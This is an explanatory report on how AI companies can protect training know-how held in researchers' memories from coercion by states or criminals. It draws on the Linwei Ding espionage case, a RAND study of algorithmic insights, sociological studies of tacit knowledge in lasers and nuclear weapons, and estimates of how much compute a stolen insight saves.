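# Protecting AI research knowledge held in researchers' memories from coercion

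## Why remembered knowledge escapes access controls

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of learned numbers, called model weights, which the company that made it can keep on a few guarded servers. The knowledge of how to make such a model is harder to confine. Some of it is in code and documents, but the rest is in the memories of the people who did the work. They know how they designed the model, which techniques, settings and data choices they combined to train it (the training recipe), and what they tried that failed. A foreign state or a criminal group might try to get that knowledge by coercion, which means threatening to harm a person or people close to them in order to obtain knowledge or cooperation. The usual tools of information security do little to prevent this, as two thefts, one real and one hypothetical, show.

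### A theft of files and a theft from memory

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, was convicted of economic espionage in January 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account over roughly a year from May 2022. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded it all to his own computer. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and coordinating software of Google's AI supercomputers, so they were more about the equipment and software used to train models than about training methods.

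According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged in the original indictment that the uploads began on 21 May 2022 and ended on 2 May 2023. Such exact dates suggest that a server had recorded the transfers, although the Justice Department's announcement did not explain how Google traced them.

Ding's lawyers argued from the first day that the documents were not legally trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret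 verdicts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

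Ding had more to offer than documents. In November 2023, he circulated a paper for his Chinese start-up. Its pitch began, "We have experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform", according to the indictment, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes. The charges concerned copied files, but he would have taken whatever experience he had with him even if he had copied nothing.

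Now suppose another engineer, who works on training methods at an AI company, copies nothing. She flies home to visit her parents, and a stranger there threatens to harm them unless she explains how her team trains its models. She talks for an afternoon. Her employer has no upload or cloud account to investigate, and she has strong reason to keep quiet when she gets back.

### What she would be giving away

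*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American policy research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls this kind of knowledge an algorithmic insight. It defines the term as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable or cheaper to run. The definition covers practical implementation as well as the idea, but excludes model weights, raw data, computing power and anything that machine-learning researchers in general already know.

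They sort insights by the stage at which developers use them:

- **Pretraining and training-time insights** concern the design of a model and its training from scratch. One example is the finding that, with a fixed budget of computing power, it can pay to train a smaller model on more data.
- **Post-training insights** improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and developers train it towards the ones that people prefer.
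- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which can take less time than having the large model write every word itself.

Researchers have published all three examples, so none is secret today, but each was once new and fits into a sentence. Making the method work also takes settings, code and some tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Even without these, a competent rival who hears the sentence knows what to try next.

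In early 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described many algorithmic secrets as "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and said that the people trying to steal them "may be succeeding", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage at the time, and he gave no evidence for either the figure or the thefts. His remark is therefore poor evidence of what a secret is worth, though it does suggest what worries the head of an AI company.

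Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties in which insights differ, and these matter a good deal to someone choosing whom to threaten. One is size. A single person can remember a trick that takes a few lines to write down, but nobody can recite a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. Access is how many people need the insight to do their jobs, and every one of them is a possible target. Medium is where the insight is stored, whether in code, design documents, slides or somebody's memory. A training recipe can be in all of these at once, so a company that locks down the code has protected only one copy. Observability is how much an outsider can work out from the product itself. A coercer gains little by threatening someone for information the product reveals, and is more likely to seek a subtle training trick that leaves no outward sign.

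An insight's value to the person who gets it depends partly on its transferability and shelf life. An insight is transferable if it works on other models, hardware and tasks. Its shelf life is how long it gives an advantage before something better replaces it or someone else finds it, which can be weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design on which modern language models are based. Participants in their workshop thought an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is expert opinion and nobody has measured it, but the example is convincing because the core of the idea is short.

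### Where access controls stop working

An access control is any rule or mechanism that decides who may open a file, system or room, and it acts when someone tries to open it. When a researcher requests a document, the system checks her identity and whether her role entitles her to the document, then decrypts it or refuses, and logs the request. An administrator can later withdraw her permission or wipe her laptop remotely. These measures all depend on the information staying where the system can control access to it.

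Access controls check whether a researcher may open a document, but they can't control what she remembers after reading it. She may have passed that check legitimately months ago, because her job required her to read the document. Nobody can log what she recalls while visiting her parents, or encrypt her memory so that only her employer can understand it. When she resigns, the company closes her account and takes back her badge, but she still knows the method. Some systems put a different hidden fingerprint in each recipient's copy of a document to identify who leaked it, but this doesn't work if she paraphrases the content aloud.

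Access controls did not stop Ding either. He had a legitimate login, and his uploads went on for almost a year. Prosecutors also alleged, according to Mint, that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge several times to make him appear to be in the office. But copying on that scale left evidence for investigators to find. Remembered knowledge can be disclosed without passing through access controls or leaving such evidence.

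The weights of a leading model, by contrast, are far too large for anyone to memorise or photograph from a screen, so a thief has to move a lot of data through some channel, and defenders can watch the channels. An insight can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a whiteboard, which convey far too little data to be useful for stealing weights. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that cyber controls alone are insufficient.

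Much of the work on AI security concerns things that a company can secure with technical controls. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. The ten areas ranked most important include protected hardware for weights, code and data in use, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights. Personnel vetting is on the wider agenda but not in the top ten. The ranking covers AI security as a whole, so it does not assess coercion specifically, but it gives some idea of where the field's attention goes.

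Access controls affect memory only by determining what a person reads in the first place. A researcher cannot reveal a method she never learned. Compartmentalization, the practice of dividing knowledge among groups so that no one holds more than their share, relies on this, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their five security levels around it.

### Coercion, bribery, elicitation and a change of job

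There are easier ways than threats to get knowledge out of a researcher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to a stolen insight, including several that work on people. Some employees willingly give up secrets for a bribe or for a cause they believe in; the listed examples include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for money. Elicitation depends on the victim not noticing it. A friendly stranger at a conference asks questions that feel like shop talk, and the researcher, used to open discussion, answers them. A researcher who moves to a competitor openly takes her knowledge with her, and may not recognise which parts of it her old employer considers secret.

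Under coercion, the researcher knows what is happening and does not want it. This affects which remedies work. Good pay and attention to grievances make bribery less tempting, and training helps people spot leading questions. For departing staff, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, exit screening and a clear explanation of the consequences of sharing. But someone whose parents are in danger may well see a lawsuit as the lesser threat. However, an unwilling source, unlike a willing one, has a motive to report the approach, provided she can do so without making matters worse.

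An approach that begins as something close to bribery can turn into extortion, because an adversary who has no leverage over a researcher can create it. He asks her for a small favour that seems harmless, then reveals that it was a serious breach, perhaps a crime, and threatens to turn her in unless she carries on.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe threats against family members as the extreme end of extortion, a point they take from RAND's earlier report on model weights, but they cite no incident from the AI industry. The twenty experts they consulted rated threats from human intelligence, meaning spying that works through people, as highly feasible for attackers at every level from amateurs to leading states. But those experts focused on carelessness in casual conversations, conference talks and social events, and feasibility ratings don't measure how often attacks happen. The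 engineer threatened through her parents is therefore a hypothetical case, and a company deciding how much to spend on her protection would need evidence that this catalogue does not contain.

A company cannot rule out a leak of remembered knowledge just because no copy of its model has appeared elsewhere. The Washington Times (2024) reported an account from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. An insider had told his team that a security official at an AI company was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's own had appeared in China. The account is second-hand and the official is anonymous, but the reasoning is flawed whether or not the account is accurate, because a training method extracted in conversation need not produce a similar model. It might instead lower a rival's computing bill or make the rival's model slightly better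 than expected, and either could have an innocent cause.

### The argument, and a test for defences

The case for treating memory as a separate security problem comes down to a short argument:

1. Researchers remember things that would be valuable to a rival developer.
2. Threats can extract at least some of what they remember.
3. Access controls do not reach knowledge that a researcher has already learned.
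4. So a developer that wants to limit the loss must reduce what each researcher knows, what that knowledge is worth to a coercer, or the coercer's reach.

The claim about access controls is the strongest of these. It is also hard to dispute that researchers remember valuable things, but how much they remember is uncertain. If the useful knowledge is spread across a team and its code, one person's memory may give a rival only a fragment. The claim about extraction is more open to doubt, because a frightened person may lie or misremember, and she cannot dictate a skill she has never put into words.

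Some researchers would refuse to answer under coercion, or would successfully deceive their questioner, but a company cannot know in advance which ones. A security plan that depends on refusal would also require employees to accept harm to their families to protect a trade secret.

It is safer to assume that a coerced researcher will reveal everything she knows, including methods, passwords, colleagues' names and the layout of the company's systems, and to test whether each proposed defence would still hold. Non-disclosure agreements and training in how to withstand questioning fail this test. A rule that two people must approve the opening of a sensitive file passes, because her knowledge alone can't open it. A coercer who wants the file has to make her go back into the company's systems, where permissions and logs apply again. Withholding information from her also passes, because she can't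 reveal what she never learned. An insight that competitors would have found within a month passes in a weaker sense, since she can describe all of it but the company loses only a month's lead.

Measures that limit the coercer's reach, such as travel rules or help for threatened relatives, can prevent a researcher from being coerced into talking, which may matter a great deal to her and her family. But they do not reduce the loss once she has talked.

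## What can be extracted from a coerced expert's memory

If the engineer whose parents are under threat decides to tell the truth, what the stranger learns still depends on the form of her knowledge. Some of it is compact ideas, such as a new way to arrange the parts of a model, and some is exact settings, the numbers that she and her colleagues chose for a training run. She also remembers what they tried that failed, and she has the tacit skill to make it all work.

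### Four kinds of remembered knowledge

A compact idea is the easiest to extract. Before researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, most language models read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once. Its core operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the words, and QKᵀ scores how well each pair of words matches. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a row in Q or K, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the result for each word is a weighted average of the rows of V. Before publication, even an incomplete explanation from an insider could have been enough to reproduce it, because a competent listener who wasn't told about √d would probably have noticed the scores growing and added a similar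 correction.

Gaps in memory matter more for exact settings. The transformer's designers raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, over the first few thousand steps and then lowered it. Someone who knows the formula but not this schedule may get a model that trains badly and have to search for a better schedule. The engineer may not be able to help him much. People are poor at remembering numbers that mean little to them, and she may have typed a value into a file once and never looked at it again. She is more likely to remember the few settings her team argued about.

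A coercer doesn't need a researcher to remember every setting, because partial recall can save a lot of searching. Ten settings with five plausible values each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible combinations. If the researcher remembers eight of the ten correctly, only 25 combinations remain. The real saving would be smaller, because developers don't search by trying every combination.

The idea behind training from human feedback can be explained briefly, but the settings don't transfer well. A developer trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the main model towards answers with high predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If the penalty is too weak, the main model may learn odd answers that score well but that people dislike. If it is too strong, the model hardly changes. The engineer might remember the exact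 strength her team used, but the best value depends on the model and the preference data, so a rival with different data will have to find his own.

Knowledge of what failed can be as short as an idea and as hard to discover. Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, planned to detonate plutonium by using a gun to fire one piece into another. In the spring of 1944, its scientists found that plutonium from reactors gave off far more stray neutrons than they had expected, which would probably have started the chain reaction too early. They abandoned the gun in July, and the crisis nearly led the laboratory's director to resign, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) recounts in *Knowing Machines*. Anyone who had been there could have explained in one sentence why the laboratory gave up on the gun.

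AI developers also spend money on approaches that fail. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the computing cost of one model's final training run, it left out the cost of earlier research and trial experiments, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. But a coercer may find it awkward to collect knowledge of what failed. Few people keep a mental list of their failures, so he has to ask the expert about each possibility or let her talk for a long time. Even honest answers may mislead him, since a method might have failed because of a bug or because her team tried it on a model that was too small.

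Tacit skill is the hardest to extract. An engineer watching a long training run may sense from the shape of a curve that something is wrong with the data, and decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. She can offer rules of thumb for this, but would find it much harder to explain when to ignore them, which she learned by watching many runs.

A real training pipeline has tens of thousands of lines of code and involves all of these kinds of knowledge. A person who helped build it can describe its overall design, give some of the settings and name several dead ends, but her sense of where it tends to break would take a long time to teach.

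### The size of a recipe

Ten bits is enough for most settings, since it can distinguish 1,024 values, or about three decimal digits. The table compares an imaginary recipe with the code and weights that might go with it. The quantities are assumed round numbers, and the last column supposes that a person dictates one setting, line or weight every ten seconds without stopping.

| Item | Assumed quantity | Size | Time to dictate |
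|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 300 settings at 10 bits each | 375 bytes | 50 minutes |
| Pipeline code | 30,000 lines at 40 bytes each | 1.2 megabytes | about 83 hours |
| Model weights | 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | about 317,000 years |

The weights are more than five billion times the size of the settings. The code is far smaller than the weights and fits on any memory stick.

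The 375 bytes cover only the values. The listener also has to know which setting each value belongs to, and shared training helps a lot with this. Competent developers know the common defaults, so the engineer can list only the settings where her team departed from them. If only 30 of the 300 settings differ, their values take 300 bits, or about 38 bytes, plus the names of the settings.

The size comparison also leaves out the work that remains for the recipient. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's studies of both weights and insights, said that running a finished model costs very little. He added that a weight thief's other needs, such as the exact architecture and some understanding of machine learning, are minor next to the cost of producing the weights. Somebody who has extracted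 a recipe still has to produce the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a recipe is valuable only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, although one without them might sell it to somebody better equipped.

### What laser builders could not learn from paper

Sociologists have studied how much recipients of knowledge have to work out for themselves. In the summer of 1971, Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had operated the first one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The device was small and cost £500 to £2,000. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he interviewed scientists at all seven laboratories, and later at the North American ones from which the technique had come. Whether a laboratory's laser worked gave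 him an unusually clear measure of whether it had acquired the knowledge.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between laboratories. A visit was often not enough, and builders whose lasers failed went back with more questions. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

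Part of the trouble was that the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the machining had to be very precise. One British group found this impossibly difficult. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

The opposite mistake was to overlook something important. *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, describes builders who worked from a circuit diagram and naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode too long, and its inductance, a resistance to sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a frame that held the capacitor close to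 the electrode, and they built one too.

A frightened expert can't reveal a detail whose importance she has never noticed. In Collins's case, however, the missing detail was that the wire had to be short, which was easy to explain once somebody had found it. Some of what Collins counted as tacit was perhaps only unnoticed. A coercer who can come back and tell the expert that his version doesn't work may get the answer on the second or third attempt.

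Another explanation for the failures is that researchers deliberately left information out of the early papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always gave enough detail to show that you had done the work but never enough to let others do it. Readers of such articles lacked explicit information as well as skill, and the study doesn't fully separate the two. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Even then, one American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins did not yet know whether that attempt would succeed.

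Collins found a similar problem, over a longer period, with measurements of how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating. Russian scientists had made these measurements about twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat them, in 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes some of the delay, though not necessarily all, to a failure to transfer tacit knowledge.

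The laser builders also withheld information without lying. They answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and the visitors often didn't know enough to ask about the important parts. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A coerced researcher could try the same. This might work against a questioner who has only a list of topics, but it would be harder against someone who trains models for a living.

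### Bomb designers, and the objections to their evidence

MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Collins's ideas to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in his book. They wanted to know whether designing a bomb depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could forget how to do it. They drew on the history of Los Alamos and of other countries' bomb programmes, and on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so they concerned how designers work rather than the design of any particular weapon.

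Scientists at Los Alamos understood the principles of the bomb before they did most of the work of building it. The physicist Robert Serber set out those principles, with numbers, in five lectures to the first recruits in April 1943. A year earlier, Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, had thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory eventually had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it also took on the purification of plutonium. Its staff had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, make crucibles for molten metal, and set off an explosive shell at every point almost simultaneously.

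The weapons designers interviewed from the late 1980s on had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they didn't trust the programs without experienced judgement. They called a prediction pretty good if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

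MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this testimony. Some of it came from people arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, and designers have an obvious interest in describing their skill as irreplaceable. They had also worked on highly refined weapons, in which small errors matter more than in a large, crude bomb. As far as anyone knows, the first test by every country that followed the United States succeeded, though one would expect some failures if the skill were very hard to recreate.

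MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that later builders gain something just from knowing how hard others found the task, that they can borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and that there may be simpler ways to build a crude bomb.

The founding staff of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could consult the records of Los Alamos, yet their first two tests, in 1953, failed embarrassingly. This was partly because they tried a different design, so the failures don't show that the records were inadequate. Livermore later asked three physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified sources, an experiment described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced a design but never had to build it. They also had help that a real newcomer would lack, because they could describe any test they wanted in writing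 and anonymous bomb designers would calculate the result.

These studies suggest that even capable people with a good description still have to do the practical work, and that the description may leave out things its author never thought to mention. But the description shows them that the work will succeed and roughly where to start. The studies give no reason to think that tacit knowledge can permanently stop a determined, well-funded group.

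### Whether software depends less on skill

AI research might seem to escape most of this because its product is code. A program that works on one computer will usually work much the same way on another of the same kind. By contrast, the British team that copied the American bomb never found a way to stop its explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, and filled the gaps with PVC tape. AI developers can also record every setting of a training run in a file, which leaves less for a colleague to guess.

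A coerced researcher does not have the code with her. If skilled engineers have put much of their judgement into a program, a thief who copies the file gets that judgement too. A coercer who has only the researcher's account needs his own engineers to write the program again and make those choices themselves. Because AI work ends in code, stealing files is therefore much more rewarding than relying on a researcher's memory.

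The weapons designers also had very large programs and still said they needed judgement, but AI developers get much more feedback from theirs. The designers' programs only simulated explosions, and real tests to check them against were rare. An AI developer's program produces the actual model, and he can train small versions as often as his computing budget allows. With that much feedback, engineers can probably rebuild a missing skill faster than bomb designers could. The largest training runs are an exception, because they are expensive and a developer does few of them. Deciding whether a trick that works on a small model will still work on a huge one seems to require judgement more like the designers'.

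How useful the information is also depends on who receives it. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. A company that trains large models has engineers who can diagnose an unstable run or clean a dataset, so it might need only the idea and a few numbers. A criminal group with no such engineers would probably have to find a buyer. These are inferences from cases involving lasers and bombs. Testing them would require following one training method from developer to developer, as Collins did with the laser, and recording what the recipients had to go back and ask.

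### Recall under threat

Even knowledge that is easy to explain may come out wrong when the person explaining it is terrified. Some of the most realistic experiments on fear and memory come from American military survival schools, where trainees go through a mock captivity. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues studied 509 of these trainees in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure to highly intense stress* (2004). According to Talan's *Eyewitness accounts highly flawed, study says*, half went through a thirty-minute, high-stress interrogation that included the threat of physical violence. A day later, the researchers asked the trainees to pick their interrogator from a line-up or a set of photographs.

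Nearly seven in ten people in the high-stress group made a mistaken identification, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Study Finds High Risk of Error in Eyewitness Identification* (2025). Those who were certain of their choice were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts.

A later study by Morgan's team covered more than 800 Navy and Marine Corps personnel who had spent three days in a mock prison camp with little sleep or food. The team tested whether misleading suggestions could alter the trainees' memories of the camp. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Ah yes, I remember it well* reported that the team may have been the first to show that such suggestions can alter recent memories.

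Both studies concern memories that people formed during the ordeal, and the earlier one concerns faces, so they don't show that a threatened researcher will get seven settings in ten wrong. The engineer learned her recipe in ordinary working conditions and used it for months. Fear may still make it harder for her to retrieve, but these experiments did not test that. They do suggest that a coercer can't take her confidence as proof that she is right. They also suggest that if he asks a leading question, such as whether her team lowered the learning rate, she may just repeat his guess.

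Unlike an ordinary interrogator, the coercer can also check the researcher's answer by trying the method. His engineers could train two small models on the same data with the same computing power, one with the claimed method and one without it, and compare their errors on text that neither has seen. They would then repeat the comparison with different random starting points to see whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. For some methods this might take only hours. A researcher who invents a trick on the spot therefore runs a serious risk of being caught, which would also put her parents in danger.

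This check works much better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Some methods help only large models, so a small run would wrongly suggest that they don't work. A coercer also can't tell from a failed run whether the researcher lied, she forgot a detail, or his own engineers made a mistake, so an honest researcher may suffer for it. Collins heard of a British group that built what seemed an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't make it operate, had no idea why, and gave up. Claims about failure take the most effort to verify. If a researcher says that her team tried something and it didn't work, the obvious way to check is to repeat the work, which the coercer hoped to avoid. This gives her some room to mislead him, unless he can compare her account with a second source.

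### What states obtained from experts

The British bomb project is a rare test of what willing experts can reconstruct from memory. More than twenty British scientists had worked in different parts of Los Alamos during the war. A 1946 American law ended the collaboration, and under their agreement with the Americans they had left their written records behind. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the scientists therefore helped to compile a manual from memory, hoping to duplicate the American bomb without repeating all the laboratory's work.

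They were able to list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly. They had more trouble with numbers, and had to repeat experiments whose detailed results were still at Los Alamos. They remembered some useful tricks for handling plutonium but knew little about its metallurgy, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that would not react with molten plutonium. This pattern fits the distinction between ideas, settings and skill quite well. These experts were willing, and had time to think and colleagues to correct them, so a single frightened person would probably remember less.

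Britain took five years, from 1947 to 1952, to test a bomb, while the Americans had needed about three for the original. Poor recall does not explain the whole difference. Britain had fewer resources for producing plutonium, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. The team also changed the design of the bomb's core, mainly because it thought an aircraft could not safely take off with the weapon fully assembled.

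The man with the best memory in the British team was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who was secretly working for the Soviet Union. He is the obvious comparison for a coerced expert because he told the Soviets what he knew willingly. He could prepare his material, take papers with him and arrange to meet a courier again. In June 1945, he handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. (He had also removed written material from Los Alamos that later helped the British, so their manual was not purely a work of memory.)

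The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the original. No member of the American project joined the Soviet one, so the Soviet project's leaders had to rely on documents. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, cites Yakov Terletsky, a Soviet physicist who looked in the intelligence service's safes. He found about 10,000 pages of mostly American secret reports, which is more than anyone could dictate under interrogation.

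Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments his team had to do. He had reason to stress his own team's achievement, but the project's growth supports his claim to some extent. When he asked for 70 people for his first design facility, officials wondered why he needed so many, and he eventually needed several times more. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that the information did give the Soviet team enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had, since the team knew which path had worked.

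The Soviets took four years to build a bomb with documents but no veterans of the American project, while the British took five with veterans but few documents. The difference doesn't show whether documents are worth more than people, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, which no amount of information could replace, and they had different resources for doing so. An AI developer that extracted a recipe but lacked computing power would be in a similar position.

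Force played a larger part in the Soviet missile programme. In October 1946, in Operation Osoaviakhim, Soviet authorities took more than two thousand German specialists to the Soviet Union with their families. They included rocket engineers under Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on the V-2 missile. These engineers helped launch V-2s in the Soviet Union in 1947, and a Soviet copy flew the following year. This quick result cannot be credited to the deportees' memories alone, because the Soviets also had captured rockets and drawings, and their own engineers had already worked beside Germans in occupied Germany. The Soviets later kept the Germans apart from their main design work and sent most of them home during the 1950s, which suggests that the specialists were most useful in the early years.

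Iraq's treatment of two nuclear scientists shows how unevenly coercion can work. The regime arrested Hussain al-Shahristani in 1979 and tortured him, but he refused to work on a bomb and remained in prison until he escaped in 1991. His colleague, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, protested against the arrest and was himself detained for more than a year. He then agreed to cooperate and became a leader of the weapons programme. Iraq obtained a decade of work and management from him rather than a secret it could write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi note in their newspaper article that Iraq had not produced enough nuclear material for a single bomb by its defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, and that even where it managed to buy the right equipment, its staff needed time to learn to operate it.

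Two scientists are too few to show how often people give in. The type of coercion also differs, since the captors of the Iraqi and German specialists wanted them to work for years, while the engineer visiting her parents faces one conversation.

### One interrogation and years of forced work

In a single afternoon, a knowledgeable questioner could expect to learn a researcher's main ideas, the settings she happened to remember, and the failures he thought to ask about. He would be unlikely to learn much of her tacit skill. Even a small training run may take longer than the conversation, so he would have to let her go before he could finish checking whether she told the truth.

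If he can keep threatening her parents, however, he does not need to finish questioning her that day. She goes back to work, his engineers try the method, and when it fails he calls her. This is close to how the laser builders learned, with a visit, a failed attempt and more questions, and it could bring out details she didn't know were important. It is probably his most productive option short of abducting her, but it is riskier than a single meeting. Every call gives her another chance to report him, and if he asks for something she has forgotten, she has to look it up in systems that log what she opens.

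Years of forced work can transfer skill as well, because the captor's engineers learn by working beside the expert. The weapons designers' estimate of five years to train a useful newcomer suggests how slow this can be, although an experienced AI team would start with far more of the necessary skill. A captive may also refuse, as Shahristani did, or work slowly and badly in ways that are hard to distinguish from honest difficulty. When a researcher disappears, her employer can assume that everything she knew has been compromised and decide which methods it can still treat as secret. If she is instead interrogated for an afternoon and tells no one, her employer has no reason to reassess which methods are still secret.

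## What one remembered insight is worth in compute and time

A coercer who spends an afternoon with the engineer may learn a few ideas and some of the settings that go with them. Their worth to a rival developer depends on how much computing power they save and how long the rival would otherwise have needed to make up the difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately put no figure on the theft of any particular insight, but published estimates of how fast AI methods improve allow a rough calculation.

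### From a compute multiplier to months

Suppose a developer needs $90 million of computing to train a model to some standard, and a new method lets it reach the same standard for $30 million. The method has a compute multiplier of 3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If the developer still spends the full $90 million, it has $270 million of effective compute and gets the model that would have cost that much with the old method.

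A rival's effective compute also grows without any theft, because it buys more chips and its researchers find better methods or read about them. Let g be the factor by which it grows in a year, so that after t years it has grown by gᵗ. An insight with multiplier m gives the rival immediately what it would otherwise have had only when gᵗ reached m. Solving gᵗ = m for t gives the time saved:

t = ln m / ln g

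Here ln is the natural logarithm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the training compute of leading models grows about fivefold, which together make g = 15. For an insight with a multiplier of 3, t is 1.10 divided by 2.71, or 0.41 years (about 4.9 months). A rival that can't get more chips, perhaps because of export controls, has only the threefold improvement in algorithms. Its g is 3, so the same insight saves it twelve months.

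| Compute multiplier | Months saved if compute grows fivefold a year (g = 15) | Months saved if compute is fixed (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 12 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 25 |

An insight that triples effective compute saves more time for a rival with fixed compute, because that rival has no other quick way to get the same gain. A rival that is buying chips will soon have the extra capacity anyway.

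These figures assume steady growth, although real developers get their chips in large batches. They also assume that the rival uses the insight immediately. If its engineers take two months to make it work, the 4.9-month head start shrinks to 2.9 months. The figures further assume that the rival doesn't already have a method that does the same job, and that the multiplier holds at the size of model it trains. The formula gives only the size of the head start, and how long the rival keeps it depends on the insight's shelf life.

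### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error L from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The analysis lets N and D count for more each year, as if every weight and every word had become more effective, and finds the yearly growth that best fits the historical models. The computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

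That estimate is less certain than its frequent use suggests. With updated data, Epoch AI puts the 95 percent confidence interval at 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The model also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date, but those with the most computing power may also have the best methods, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued that true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

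*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to newer models. It combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, because most benchmarks stop being informative within a year or two, when the best models get nearly everything right. It modelled capability as k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the methods and data. It estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each generation had the same training recipe but different amounts of compute. On average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k varied so much between the three generations that estimates of the yearly improvement range from none to 50-fold.

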